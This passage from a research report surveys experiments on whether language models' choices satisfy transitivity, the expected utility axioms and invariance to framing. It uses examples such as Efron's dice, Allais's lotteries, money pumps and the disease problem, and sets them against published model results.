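where p_ij is the share of answers that chose i over j. Even an agent with one noisy ranking will show some shortfall in a limited sample. To estimate how much, the researchers fitted a curve that converts the gap between two items' average win rates into a choice probability. They used it to simulate 1,000 sets of answers, all of which came from a single ranking with noise. Using average win rates in place of the hidden scores is an approximation, which works best when the scores are not too spread out.

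The real shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones. They remained larger when the researchers analyzed each wording of the prompt and each order of the options separately, so pooling different prompts did not create the effect. In one example from the dilemmas, GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

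The excess was often small. With the wording and order held fixed, it averaged between 2.6 and 9.2 percentage points on the moral dilemmas, depending on the model. On city populations, the average fell almost steadily as parameter count increased, from 6.3 points for OLMo 3 7B to 0.02 for Qwen 3.6 35B. The same two models had nearly equal excesses on the dilemmas, at 9.2 and 8.6 points. This pattern fits the view that training mainly removes inconsistencies that it scores, since only the population questions have correct answers. But the seven models come from several families, so the trend may have other causes.

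The result also excludes a narrower kind of noise than it might seem to. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, show that even weak stochastic transitivity can fail if the noise is independent but differs from option to option. Their example uses a famous set of dice:

| Die | Faces |
|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
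| C | 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| D | 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 |

With Efron's four dice, A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A, each with probability 2/3. If an agent scored four options by rolling these dice, its majority choices would form a cycle, even though each option's score has a fixed average and independent noise.

The utility model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted also allows noise to differ between outcomes. It rules out cycles in the majority choices but does not guarantee that choices follow the strong rule. Suppose A has mean utility 2, and B and C both have mean utility 0. A and B have variance 0.5, while C has variance 8, perhaps because its description is vague. The model predicts that A is chosen over B 98 per cent of the time, B over C 50 per cent of the time, and A over C only 75 per cent of the time. Chawla and colleagues' test would count this as a violation. A violation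 on that test therefore casts doubt on models with equal noise, but not on every model with one score per option.

### Fewer cycles than a noisy ranking predicts

Jee and Shaw's film experiment, reported in August 2026, seems to support the opposite conclusion. It tested eight models, a smaller and a larger one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Alibaba. Each model made 20,000 choices between films from a list of 200. Between 3.8 and 12.7 per cent of triples formed cycles, depending on the model. Jee and Shaw then fitted a score to each film and simulated an agent that chose randomly according to those scores. This agent's choices formed cycles in 16.1 to 19.9 per cent of triples, more than the real model's in every case. They found the same pattern for violations of moderate and strong stochastic transitivity.

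The two experiments allowed different amounts of randomness. Jee and Shaw used temperature 0, at which a model nearly always repeats its answer, but their simulated agent drew a fresh random answer each time. A model that repeats itself can easily look more orderly than such an agent. Chawla and colleagues sampled many answers to each question at each model's usual temperature and estimated the probabilities behind them. Jee and Shaw's result shows that the film choices were well organised, but the remaining cycles were not necessarily noise. At temperature 0, many of them would probably reappear if a trader asked the same questions in the same order.

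Jee and Shaw also found higher cycle rates than Mazeika and colleagues, who reported a rate of less than 1 per cent for the largest models. The selection of pairs may explain some of the difference, because Jee and Shaw concentrated on films that a model seemed to value about equally as the experiment went on, and close choices are the most likely to produce cycles. They also compared each model's film rankings across five separate runs. The most and least stable rankings both came from smaller models, GPT-5.4 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, so stability did not simply increase with size.

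### Several rankings instead of one

Chawla and colleagues explain the violations by comparing a model to the electorate described earlier, which had three equally common rankings: ABC, BCA and CAB. If a model draws on each ranking equally often, it chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time, which forms a cycle even though none of the rankings contains one. More samples would measure these proportions more precisely but would not remove the cycle.

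The researchers looked for such rankings by fitting a statistical model that allows up to five of them, with some random answers mixed in. They summarised the result as an effective number of rankings, which gives less weight to rankings used less often. Two rankings used equally often count as 2, while a split of 90 to 10 counts as about 1.4.

The effective number of rankings ranged from 1.00 to 4.89, with the highest figure coming from DeepSeek-R1 14B on the moral dilemmas. Gemma 4 31B had 1.00 on the dilemmas, populations and half-lives, but 3.12 on jokes. Human answers to the dilemmas gave 2.57. In the most common human ranking, a car protects children and pregnant women, while in the second most common it protects law-abiding people of high status. Gemma 4 31B's single ranking resembles the first.

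A model can produce several rankings without having several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about populations split into about three rankings. Denver is the third-largest city in the list in two of these, which have a combined weight of 41 per cent, and 41st in the most common one. It is actually the 19th-largest city in the United States. The model seems to have conflicting information about Denver and to use different parts of it at different times.

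To check whether the extra rankings were just fitting noise, the researchers hid all the answers for a fifth of the pairs and predicted them from the rest. In most cases the mixture predicted the hidden answers at least as well as a single ranking did. It helped most on half-lives and the moral dilemmas, and little or not at all on populations and jokes.

The mixture of rankings does not explain every violation. On the moral dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B violated the strong rule 3.3 percentage points more often than expected from noise, even though the researchers inferred only one ranking. Those violations must have another cause, possibly noise that differs between options or affects similar options together. The researchers say they cannot separate such noise from multiple rankings. The highest estimates of the number of rankings are also uncertain, because 4.89 is close to the limit of five and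 the method was less accurate on artificial data with five rankings.

These models have between 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, so we cannot tell from them whether the strongest models have one ranking or many. There is also no clear trend between two generations of Google's Gemma. From Gemma 3 12B to Gemma 4 31B, the effective number of rankings fell from 1.93 to 1.00 on the dilemmas but rose from 1.00 to 3.12 on jokes. The newer model is also larger, so we could not separate the effect of size from that of training even if the number had changed in the same direction on both tasks.

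### Does one ranking last for a whole conversation?

Whether a trader can exploit a mixture of rankings depends on how often the model switches between them. Suppose a model with the three equally likely rankings above starts with A. A trader offers to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, charging the model 1 dollar per swap and stopping as soon as it refuses.

If the model draws one ranking at the start and keeps it for the whole conversation, there are three possible results:

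| Ranking | Swaps it accepts | What it ends with |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | None | A, having paid nothing |
| B, C, A | A for C, then C for B | B, having paid $2 |
| C, A, B | A for C | C, having paid $1 |

In each case the model ends up with the top item in the ranking it used. It may have paid for two swaps when one would have been enough, but it has not paid to return to where it started.

If the model draws a new ranking at each offer, it accepts each swap with probability 2/3, so it accepts all three with probability 8/27, or about 30 per cent, and ends with A and 3 dollars less. The rankings and their probabilities are the same as before, but now the model can lose money within a single conversation.

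Keeping one ranking within each conversation does not protect a company whose conversations all spend from one account, because the trader can repeat each offer in new conversations until the model accepts. The model accepts each offer two times in three, so he needs an average of one and a half attempts per swap. He would have to wait longer if the model had a single ranking with noise, because the loop in either direction includes at least one swap that goes against the ranking, and the model would accept that swap less than half the time.

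Chawla and colleagues' results do not show whether switching occurs with every comparison or only with every new conversation. Their statistical model assumes a new draw for every comparison, but they asked each question in a separate prompt, so every comparison was also a new conversation. Both kinds of switching would have produced the same data.

Asking all three questions in each of many conversations could show whether the model draws a new ranking for each question or keeps one throughout a conversation. A third of the conversations would contain a cycle, in one direction or the other, if it drew a new ranking each time, and none would if it kept the same one. But the model would see its earlier answers and might avoid a cycle for that reason, even if it had switched rankings.

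## Do more capable models choose between gambles as expected utility theory requires?

None of the experiments described so far tested independence, the axiom about mixing gambles. The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known example of a violation in 1953.

### The Allais choices

Allais's example consists of two choices. We can describe each option as a ticket in a lottery with 100 equally likely numbers:

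| Option | Number 1 | Numbers 2 to 11 | Numbers 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 1B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| 2A | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| 2B | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Most people choose 1A, which guarantees $1 million, over 1B. They also choose 2B over 2A, because a 10 per cent chance feels much like an 11 per cent chance and 2B's prize is far larger.

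The options in each pair differ only on numbers 1 to 11. On the other 89 numbers, both options in the first pair pay $1 million, and both options in the second pay nothing. Independence requires the agent to ignore this shared part, so anyone who chooses 1A should also choose 2A. Writing u for utility, we can see that choosing 1A over 1B requires

0.11 u($1 million) > 0.10 u($5 million) + 0.01 u(nothing),

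while choosing 2B over 2A requires exactly the opposite. No utility function satisfies both, however cautious the agent is.

### How a trader can exploit the pattern

An agent with foresight can avoid the loss in Arbital's switch example, but a trader can still exploit it by asking for payment first, as with preference cycles.

Suppose the agent holds 2B. The trader will first reveal whether the winning number is between 1 and 11. If it is, 2B has become a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million, and he will offer to swap it for a sure $1 million. Suppose the agent would accept, because it likes certainty. Before the draw, the trader offers to cancel this later offer for $100:

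| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses | What it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Before the draw, pay $100 to cancel offer 2 | Keeps 2B, minus $100 | Goes to the draw, and to offer 2 if the number is 1 to 11 | Accepts, because refusing amounts to taking 2A |
| 2. After the draw, swap the gamble for $1 million | Ends with $1 million | Ends with a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million | Accepts, because it prefers the sure $1 million |

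An agent that refused offer 1 would have an 11 per cent chance of reaching offer 2 and taking $1 million, which is the same as holding 2A. It prefers 2B to 2A, even after paying $100, so it pays. But if it had refused both offers, it would have kept 2B for free and had $100 more, whatever number came up.

If the agent prefers the 10 in 11 chance of $5 million to a sure $1 million, the trader uses the first pair instead. The agent holds 1A and pays to cancel the later offer, because that offer would turn 1A into 1B.

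This pump works only if the agent treats a two-stage draw like a single draw with the same overall chances, and ranks the two options in offer 2 without regard to what it might have won or lost earlier. As with the earlier pumps, the agent must also not commit to a plan of refusing.

The pump may also fail if the agent has a preferential gap between a sure $1 million and the 10 in 11 chance. Isaac Levi explained the Allais choices by gaps of this kind. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) reports that he gave up the assumption that people can compare any two options, in which case the choices violate completeness but not independence.

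Another reply redescribes the outcomes, as Broome did for Maurice's holidays. Getting nothing after turning down a sure million may be worse than getting nothing when no sure million was on offer. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) shows that the Allais choices satisfy independence if outcomes include what would have happened under the other choice. An agent with such preferences gets something it values for its $100, because it never has to turn down a sure million.

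### Testing the four axioms on models

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The models could answer "A", "B" or "Indifferent".

| Axiom | Task | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Choose between two options, such as $100 today and $105 tomorrow, in both orders | The same option both times |
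| Transitivity | Make all three comparisons among three options, such as telling a lie that saves a life, or letting someone die by staying silent or by telling the truth | No cycle |
| Continuity | Choose between $20 and a gamble on $30 or $10, as the chance of $30 rises from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 5 | A single switch from one option to the other |
| Independence | Compare two gambles, then compare them again after mixing a third into both | The same ranking both times |

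Models complied with the theory's requirements more often when they reasoned before answering, and this held across model families and sizes. Tak and colleagues conclude that models without reasoning often fail to meet even basic requirements of rationality. Reasoning also improved results on most of the value ladders.

However, the continuity and independence prompts included an instruction to maximise monetary gain. One independence question offered a 67 per cent chance of $30 or a 67 per cent chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. The first gamble has the higher average payoff, $23.40 against $16.70, and is never worse than the second. A model that chooses the second has made an arithmetic error or ignored the instruction, so its answer is little evidence of its own attitude to risk. The instruction would also hide the Allais pattern. The average payoffs are $1 million for 1A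 and $1.39 million for 1B, then $110,000 for 2A and $500,000 for 2B. A model told to maximise money should therefore choose 1B and 2B, which satisfies independence, even if without the instruction it would choose 1A and 2B, as most people do.

A further problem with the continuity test is that the axiom requires some probability to make the agent indifferent, and that probability could always lie between two that the researchers tried. Andrews points out that continuity conditions therefore have no content for a finite set of options. The test instead measures whether a model values a gamble more as its chances improve. Buchanan and Foster found similar behaviour in models that answered without reasoning, whose preferences moved smoothly in one direction as the portfolios on offer gradually changed.

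The completeness test cannot distinguish a tie from a preferential gap. When Qwen3 8B compared $105 tomorrow with $100 today, it went back and forth about interest rates and then answered "Indifferent", which could mean either a tie or a gap.

### Choosing without an instruction to maximise money

A separate task in *Sparks of Rationality* gives better evidence, because its prompts don't give the models a goal. The models chose between a sure amount from $10 to $100 and a gamble whose average payoff was 5 to 15 per cent higher or lower. With reasoning on, Qwen3 4B switched sharply from the sure amount to the gamble at the point where the gamble's average payoff equalled the sure amount. Several models without reasoning hardly responded to the gamble's average payoff.

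Tak and colleagues also estimated how the model treated probabilities and money. Their formula for the value of a chance p of winning G dollars is

w(p) × G^ρ, where w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α).

If α and β are both 1, then w(p) = p and the agent weights outcomes by their stated probabilities. If ρ is 1, a second dollar is worth as much to the agent as the first. Qwen3 4B came close to meeting both conditions with reasoning on. The estimate of w matters more for the independence axiom, because uneven treatment of probabilities is one of the main explanations for the Allais choices. The estimate of ρ reflects only how cautious the agent is, which the axioms don't restrict.

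This suggests that reasoning moves a model toward the choices expected utility theory requires, even when nobody tells it to maximise money. But each gamble had only one prize, so no choice resembled the first Allais choice. The reasoning models in these tasks were also small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

Behaviour was less orderly in other tasks. In one, a model chose between two urns and won a prize if the ball drawn from its urn was red. One urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held an unknown mix of the two colours. Most models nearly always chose the known urn. By itself, this choice is compatible with expected utility, because the model might believe that the unknown urn contains fewer red balls. But if the model also prefers the known urn when black wins, the two choices together violate expected utility, because red and black cannot both have a less than even chance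 of being drawn from the unknown urn.

Such a model could lose money if it evaluated each bet separately. Suppose it holds two tickets on the unknown urn, one paying $30 for red and the other paying $30 for black. Together they always pay exactly $30. The model pays $1 to swap the red ticket for the same bet on the known urn, and another $1 to do the same with the black ticket. The new pair also pays exactly $30, so the model has lost $2.

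People usually demand more to sell something they own than they would pay to buy it, which psychologists call the endowment effect. Every model that Tak and colleagues tested did the opposite when pricing everyday goods. Qwen3 4B, with reasoning on, would sell items such as mugs and notebooks for $5.17 on average but pay up to $7.89 to buy them. A trader could buy an item from the model at the first price and sell it back at the second, making $2.72 each time. The human pattern is much safer, because a trader would have to buy at the higher price and sell back at the lower one.

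The researchers suspected that the model saw selling as getting rid of something unwanted, so they tried a version in which the item was a gift and someone else asked to buy it. The selling price was higher than when the prompt said the owner wanted to get rid of the item, but still below the buying price. The researchers suggest that training to be helpful makes models ask for a "fair" price rather than a profitable one.

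A prompt could also change a model's attitude to risk. When the researchers told Qwen3 4B to act afraid, it almost never gambled. When they told it to act angry, it gambled more, even when the sure amount was higher than the gamble's average payoff. A trader who can write part of the prompt might therefore buy a gamble cheaply from a model told to act afraid, then tell it to act angry and sell the gamble back at a higher price. Reasoning does not prevent these shifts, and Tak and colleagues found that it can make models more sensitive to such cues.

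### Does reasoning remove bias or noise?

*LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* tests how more recent models choose and price gambles: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. All four became more consistent at their highest reasoning settings. We can also separate two sources of disagreement between their choices and prices.

Suppose a model chooses the safer of two gambles 80 per cent of the time but gives it the higher price only 35 per cent of the time. However we pair the choices with the prices, at least 45 per cent of pairs disagree. If we pair them at random, 59 per cent disagree. The 45 per cent reflects a systematic difference between choosing and pricing, while the other 14 points could come from random variation.

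| | Lowest reasoning | Highest reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Total disagreement | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Disagreement that no pairing could remove | 34.2% | 27.1% |
| Remainder | 14.2% | 3.6% |

Higher reasoning settings removed only about a fifth of the systematic departures from expected utility theory, but about three quarters of the rest. These models rarely made mistakes when one gamble was better in every respect, so the problem was not a general inability to compare gambles.

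### When larger models answer more like people

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found a trend that seems to contradict the forecast that models become more coherent as they become more capable. They gave twelve models sixteen questions from research on human psychology. Ten were about beliefs, such as whether a run of heads makes tails more likely, and six were about preferences.

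From each of four families, the researchers tested a large model, a smaller one of the same generation and an older one, all dating from 2022 to 2024. The Claude models, for example, were Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 2. Each model answered every question 100 times. The researchers counted an answer as rational if it was consistent with expected utility theory or correct reasoning about probability, and as human-like if it matched the mistake that most people make.

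One preference question uses a problem by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In the first version, you receive $1,000 and then choose between a sure $500 more and an even chance of $1,000 more. In the second, you receive $2,000 and then choose between losing $500 for sure and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both versions offer the same final amounts, $1,500 for sure or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure amount in the first version and gamble in the second.

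The table shows the percentages of rational and human-like answers from the four large models. Where a model's percentages add up to less than 100, its remaining answers were neither.

| Bias tested (rational / human-like) | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caution about gains but not losses | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 100 / 0 |
| Weighing losses more than equal gains | 100 / 0 | 34 / 66 | 12 / 88 | 100 / 0 |
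| Distorting probabilities | 92 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 28 / 0 |
| Judging a decision in isolation | 19 / 81 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| Avoiding unknown probabilities | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| Extra impatience for immediate rewards | 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 7 / 93 |

The question about unknown probabilities comes from a 1961 experiment by Daniel Ellsberg and asks about bets on both colours. Preferring the urn with known odds for both bets can't be explained by a belief that the other urn holds fewer red balls, which was a possible explanation in the urn task that asked only about red. All four models gave the human-like answer every time.

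On beliefs, the same models did much better. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten questions, compared with five for the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash and two for the older Gemini 1.0 Pro. Bini and colleagues used regressions to estimate how generation and size changed the chance of each kind of answer, allowing for differences between families. The figures are in percentage points:

| Comparison | Preferences: rational | Preferences: human-like | Beliefs: rational | Beliefs: human-like |
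|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer instead of older | −23 | +27 | +41 | −33 |
| Larger instead of smaller | −33 | +22 | +24 | −16 |

All of these changes are statistically significant except the 22-point rise. But the preference results come from only six questions, so one or two questions could change them a lot. For the OpenAI models, larger size also doesn't mean greater capability. The researchers treated GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4, but it scored higher on MMLU (88.7 against 86.5).

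The trend does not show that larger models violate independence more often, because the six questions do not include the Allais choices. The closest question is the one on distorting probabilities, and none of the four large models ever gave the human-like answer to it. The "rational" label is also stricter than expected utility theory. An agent that gambles in both versions of the $1,500 problem is consistent and may like risk, but the researchers classed this answer as neither rational nor human-like.

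Differences in reasoning may explain much of the conflict with Tak and colleagues' results. None of these twelve models had a reasoning mode, and the answer template put the choice before the explanation, so the models normally chose before giving any reasons. Answers that a model described as analytical were about 40 points more likely to be rational than those it described as intuitive. Such descriptions may be unreliable, but the difference is consistent with the gains from reasoning mode.

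Telling the models to act as rational investors who use expected utility raised the share of rational answers on preferences by only about 4 percentage points. On the three questions most closely tied to Kahneman and Tversky's theory, adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility brought no further improvement. Adding a summary of the biases to avoid reduced the share of rational answers by about 29 points. A model may therefore fail to apply expected utility theory in its choices even if it has learned the theory.

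### Is a lottery worth the average of its outcomes?

Mazeika and colleagues tested expected utility on a broader range of outcomes than sums of money. They compared the utility a model assigns to a lottery, U(L), with the average utility of its possible outcomes:

U(L) = E[U(o)].

If a parrot has utility 1 and a kayak has utility 0, a coin flip between them should have utility 0.5. This is a demanding test because the utilities are fitted to how reliably the model chooses one option over another, and that method doesn't force the coin flip's utility to be halfway between the other two. In Andrews's summary of the finding, larger models mostly satisfy the expected utility axioms.

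An agent can match expected utility theory closely on most lotteries and still show the Allais pattern. Suppose nothing has utility 0, $1 million has utility 1 and $5 million has utility 1.11. Then 1A is worth 1 and 1B is worth 1.001, while 2A is worth 0.11 and 2B is worth 0.111. An agent that maximised expected utility would choose 1B and 2B. If certainty adds just 0.01 to the value of 1A, the agent chooses 1A and 2B instead, even though an average error of 0.01 would look like an excellent fit.

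### An early test with budgets

Economists have another way to test for a utility function, which is to give someone a budget and see what they buy as prices change. Suppose a shopper has $12 in each of two weeks:

| Week | Price of apples | Price of bread | Shopper buys | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $1 | 5 apples, 2 loaves | $9 |
| 2 | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 5 loaves | $9 |

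In week 1, the shopper bought the first basket when they could have bought the second and kept $3, so they seem to prefer the first. In week 2, they bought the second when they could have bought the first and kept $3, so they seem to prefer the second. No utility function that increases with the amount of each good can explain both choices.

The Critical Cost Efficiency Index measures how serious such contradictions are. To calculate it, we multiply every budget by the same fraction and check whether the choices still contradict each other. The index is the largest fraction that leaves no contradictions. This shopper scores 0.75, because 75 per cent of $12 is $9, which is just enough to buy the other week's basket. A shopper with no contradictions scores 1.

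Chen and colleagues used this test on GPT-3.5 in 2023, with choices about risk, time, food and sharing money with others. According to Andrews, the average score was above 0.997 in every area, higher than people score in similar experiments. This was an early sign that a language model could choose consistently, but the test involved only two goods and fairly few budgets. With three or more goods, choices can form a cycle even when no two of them conflict directly, which can't happen with two goods. A model can also get a perfect score of 1 without weighing its options, for example by always spending half its money on each good.

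A perfect score on the test does not establish expected utility either, even when the "goods" are payments in different states of the world. It shows only that some utility function over whole baskets fits the choices. That function need not be a probability-weighted average, so the model could still violate independence.

### Which attitudes to risk cost money?

Risk aversion on its own does not expose an agent to a sure loss. Suppose an agent with no other money gets utility √x from x dollars. A 50% chance of $100 has an expected utility of 5, the same as a sure $25, so the agent prefers $30 to the gamble and will sell it at that price. The buyer gains $20 on average but loses $30 half the time.

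Caution can still be expensive when a company splits its decisions across sessions. If 1,000 sessions each sell an independent gamble of this kind for $30, the company receives $30,000. Keeping all the gambles would bring in about $50,000, and almost certainly more than $45,000. Each sale looks sensible on its own, but an agent that considered the gambles together would ask for much more.

The other patterns give a trader more to work with:

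| Pattern | Fits expected utility? | How a trader could force a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent risk aversion | Yes | Cannot |
| Allais choices | No, with outcomes described as money | Charge the agent to cancel a later offer |
| Preferring known odds on both colours | No | Charge for each ticket separately |
| Buying price above selling price | No, for cheap goods | Buy the item and sell it back |
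| Choosing one gamble but pricing the other higher | No | Combine sales at the model's prices with a swap |
| Caution about gains but not losses | No, if only final amounts matter | Change how the offer describes the same amounts |

The Allais pump is the hardest of these to carry out, because the trader has to control the draw and offer a swap halfway through. The reversed endowment effect is easier to exploit, because buying an item and selling it back requires only two stated prices. This effect appeared even in models with reasoning turned on.

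The evidence that more capable models are more consistent is therefore stronger for reasoning than for size. Reasoning made small models behave more like agents that maximise average money, and any such agent satisfies independence. The effect of size is less certain, since larger models fitted expected utility better in *Utility Engineering* but gave fewer rational answers to Bini and colleagues' preference questions. A more direct test of independence than any of these experiments would be to give models of several sizes the Allais choices, with reasoning on and off and no instruction to maximise money.

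## Does describing the same choice differently still change the answer?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms apply to options regardless of how they are described. If a framing effect makes an agent prefer a sure thing to a gamble under one description but prefer the gamble under another, no utility function over the outcomes fits both choices.

Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example, from 1981, concerns a disease that threatens 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them for certain. The other has a one in three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves nobody. People tend to choose the sure programme. But they tend to choose the gamble when the same programmes are described in terms of deaths, so that 400 people will die for certain under the first and there is a one in three chance that nobody will die under the second.

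A trader needs only two options to exploit this. Suppose an agent holds the gamble and has the usual human pattern:

| Offer | How the trader describes the programmes | Agent gives | Agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | By how many people will live | The gamble and $1 | The sure programme |
| 2 | By how many people will die | The sure programme and $1 | The gamble |

The agent ends up with its original gamble and 2 dollars less. The rule of never taking anything worse than what it has turned down protects the agent only if it recognises the gamble in the second offer as the one it just gave up.

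### The disease problem with language models

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave models the disease problem and three similar ones, about a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. Each problem appeared in both wordings, 30 times per wording, and the models answered without reasoning. The last column of the table estimates how often a model would accept both of the trader's swaps if it traded as it chose, in separate conversations:

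| Model | Chose the sure option, gain wording | Chose the sure option, loss wording | Would accept both swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 23% | 64% |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 80% |

Random variation alone would produce some of these losses. If Gemini had chosen the sure option equally often under both wordings, it would still have accepted both swaps about 14 per cent of the time. The effect of wording does not shrink steadily as models become more capable, since GPT-4.1 had a larger gap between wordings than the older GPT-4o.

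Some models became more consistent when they could first read up to four cards with details such as cost and timing. GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4, but GPT-4o mini's rose from 60 to 66. Most of the cards counted against the gamble, so GPT-4.1 may simply have found better reasons to choose the sure option under both wordings.

These models had to choose one of two options, whereas Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, let seven models answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain" when asked whether someone should, for example, start a treatment or make an investment. One wording might give a 60 per cent chance of success, and the other a 40 per cent chance of failure. The wording changed the answer in 32.4 per cent of cases, but it turned a "yes" into a "no" or the reverse in only 0.6 per cent. The most common change was from "uncertain" to "no" when the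 prompt gave the chance of failure.

Forcing a model to choose can make it look more exploitable than it would be if it could refuse. A trader gains little from an agent that declines to trade when it becomes uncertain, but an agent that must always pick an option may swap anyway.

The seven models date from 2024 to 2026, and the newer ones were not always steadier:

| Model | Cases in which the wording changed the advice |
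|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 63.3% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 29.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 21.6% |

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) found a clearer division among 20 models. Those trained for mathematical reasoning were insensitive to gain and loss wording, while ordinary conversational models were highly sensitive to it. However, the loss version changes the outcomes as well as the words. In one pair, the model chooses between an 80 per cent chance of winning $5,000 and a sure $3,500, and then between an 80 per cent chance of losing $5,000 and a sure loss of $3,500. The scoring treats a model as consistent if it reverses its choice, as an agent that maximises average money would. A cautious agent could take the sure amount both times without violating expected utility, but it would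 get the lowest possible score on this pair. The result therefore suggests that reasoning models are closer to maximising average money, which is only indirect evidence that rewording a choice doesn't change their answers.

### A vote described in two ways

*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports the largest framing experiment, which covers 82 models from 11 families. Each model voted for A or B 20 times under each of two descriptions, called Scenario A and Scenario B. The models chose option B in 4.3 per cent of trials under Scenario A and 68.8 per cent under Scenario B.

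Wang and Zhang call the two descriptions logically equivalent. We can check this by comparing what each prompt tells the voter:

| Result of the vote | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| Most choose A | A voters survive, B voters die | B voters die; the prompt implies that A voters survive |
| Most choose B | A voters survive; the prompt implies that B voters do too | Everyone survives |
| Exact tie | A voters survive; the prompt implies that B voters do too | Not stated |

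On a natural reading, the two scenarios have the same rules except in the case of a tie. Scenario A also requires every living human to vote, a requirement missing from Scenario B. A more important difference is that the voter in Scenario A is told that choosing A guarantees survival, whereas the voter in Scenario B has to work this out.

Even with a perfect match, different answers would not prove that a model is inconsistent, because the best vote can depend on how other people will vote. A model might reasonably expect more people to choose B if they have all read a prompt that presents B as the way to save everyone. If it cares about the other voters, it could choose A in one scenario and B in the other without contradicting itself. A model that cares only about its own survival should choose A in both, since A is always safe.

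The size of the shift varied widely between families. The three Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while the three DeepSeek models went from choosing it 25 per cent of the time to 35 per cent, which could be due to chance. Wang and Zhang pooled the results within each family, so the results can't show whether the shift varies with size or model generation.

They do separate the trials in which the model's reply included visible reasoning. The share choosing B rose from 5.4 per cent in Scenario A to 81.1 per cent in Scenario B without visible reasoning, and from 0.3 to 25.4 per cent with it. Reasoning may have helped models notice that A is always safe. But the two groups probably contain different models, and the percentages are shares of all replies, including refusals and other unusable ones. Scenario B produced 166 unusable replies. Even if all of them came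 from its 362 trials with visible reasoning, B's share of the usable replies in that group would be 47 per cent, still well below 81.1 per cent, so unusable replies cannot explain the whole difference.

### Questions with a right answer

If a question has a correct answer, a model that changes its answer with the wording must be wrong at least once. *More or Less Wrong* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) tested six models on comparing two amounts, such as the time two people spent on home repairs. Including "more", "less" or "equal" in the prompt biased their answers towards that word. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were less affected than smaller models, but a sentence hinting that the amounts were equal still caused them to make errors. The models made fewer errors when they wrote out their reasoning first.

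*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) uses cases from law, medicine and finance. In one case, a user wants to sue a national chain whose local branch has closed, and asks whom to name in the claim. The model might be asked "Is this a courts question?" or "This is not a courts question, correct?" Other versions name a wrong category, or add a reason for choosing it. The paper counts a case as consistent only if the model answers every version correctly.

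On yes-or-no questions, nine open models with 3.8 billion to 70 billion parameters had average accuracies of 52 to 61 per cent, and none was consistent across all versions of any case. This is a strict test because each case had about 63 versions. A model that was right 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would be consistent on only 4 per cent of cases. The models' accuracy was also barely better than guessing, so their inconsistency reflects poor accuracy as well as sensitivity to wording.

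The multiple-choice questions are more informative, because guessing would score only 25 per cent:

| Model | Average accuracy | Cases with every version correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 48.4% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.5% | 10.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 58.4% | 14.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.2% | 4.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58.8% | 31.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.0% | 4.6% |
| Mistral 24B | 60.3% | 30.4% |

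Consistency rises with model size in all three families, and by a much larger factor than accuracy does. But even the best of these models answers every version correctly in less than a third of cases. The models gave only short, direct answers, so these results don't show what reasoning would add.

Model size helped less reliably in a test of social bias. In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) gave models short stories that leave out the information needed to answer a question. For example, a man and a woman stay behind after a party, and the model is asked either who was acting calmly or who was acting irrationally. These are opposite questions rather than two descriptions of one choice, but the correct answer to both is that the story doesn't give enough information to tell.

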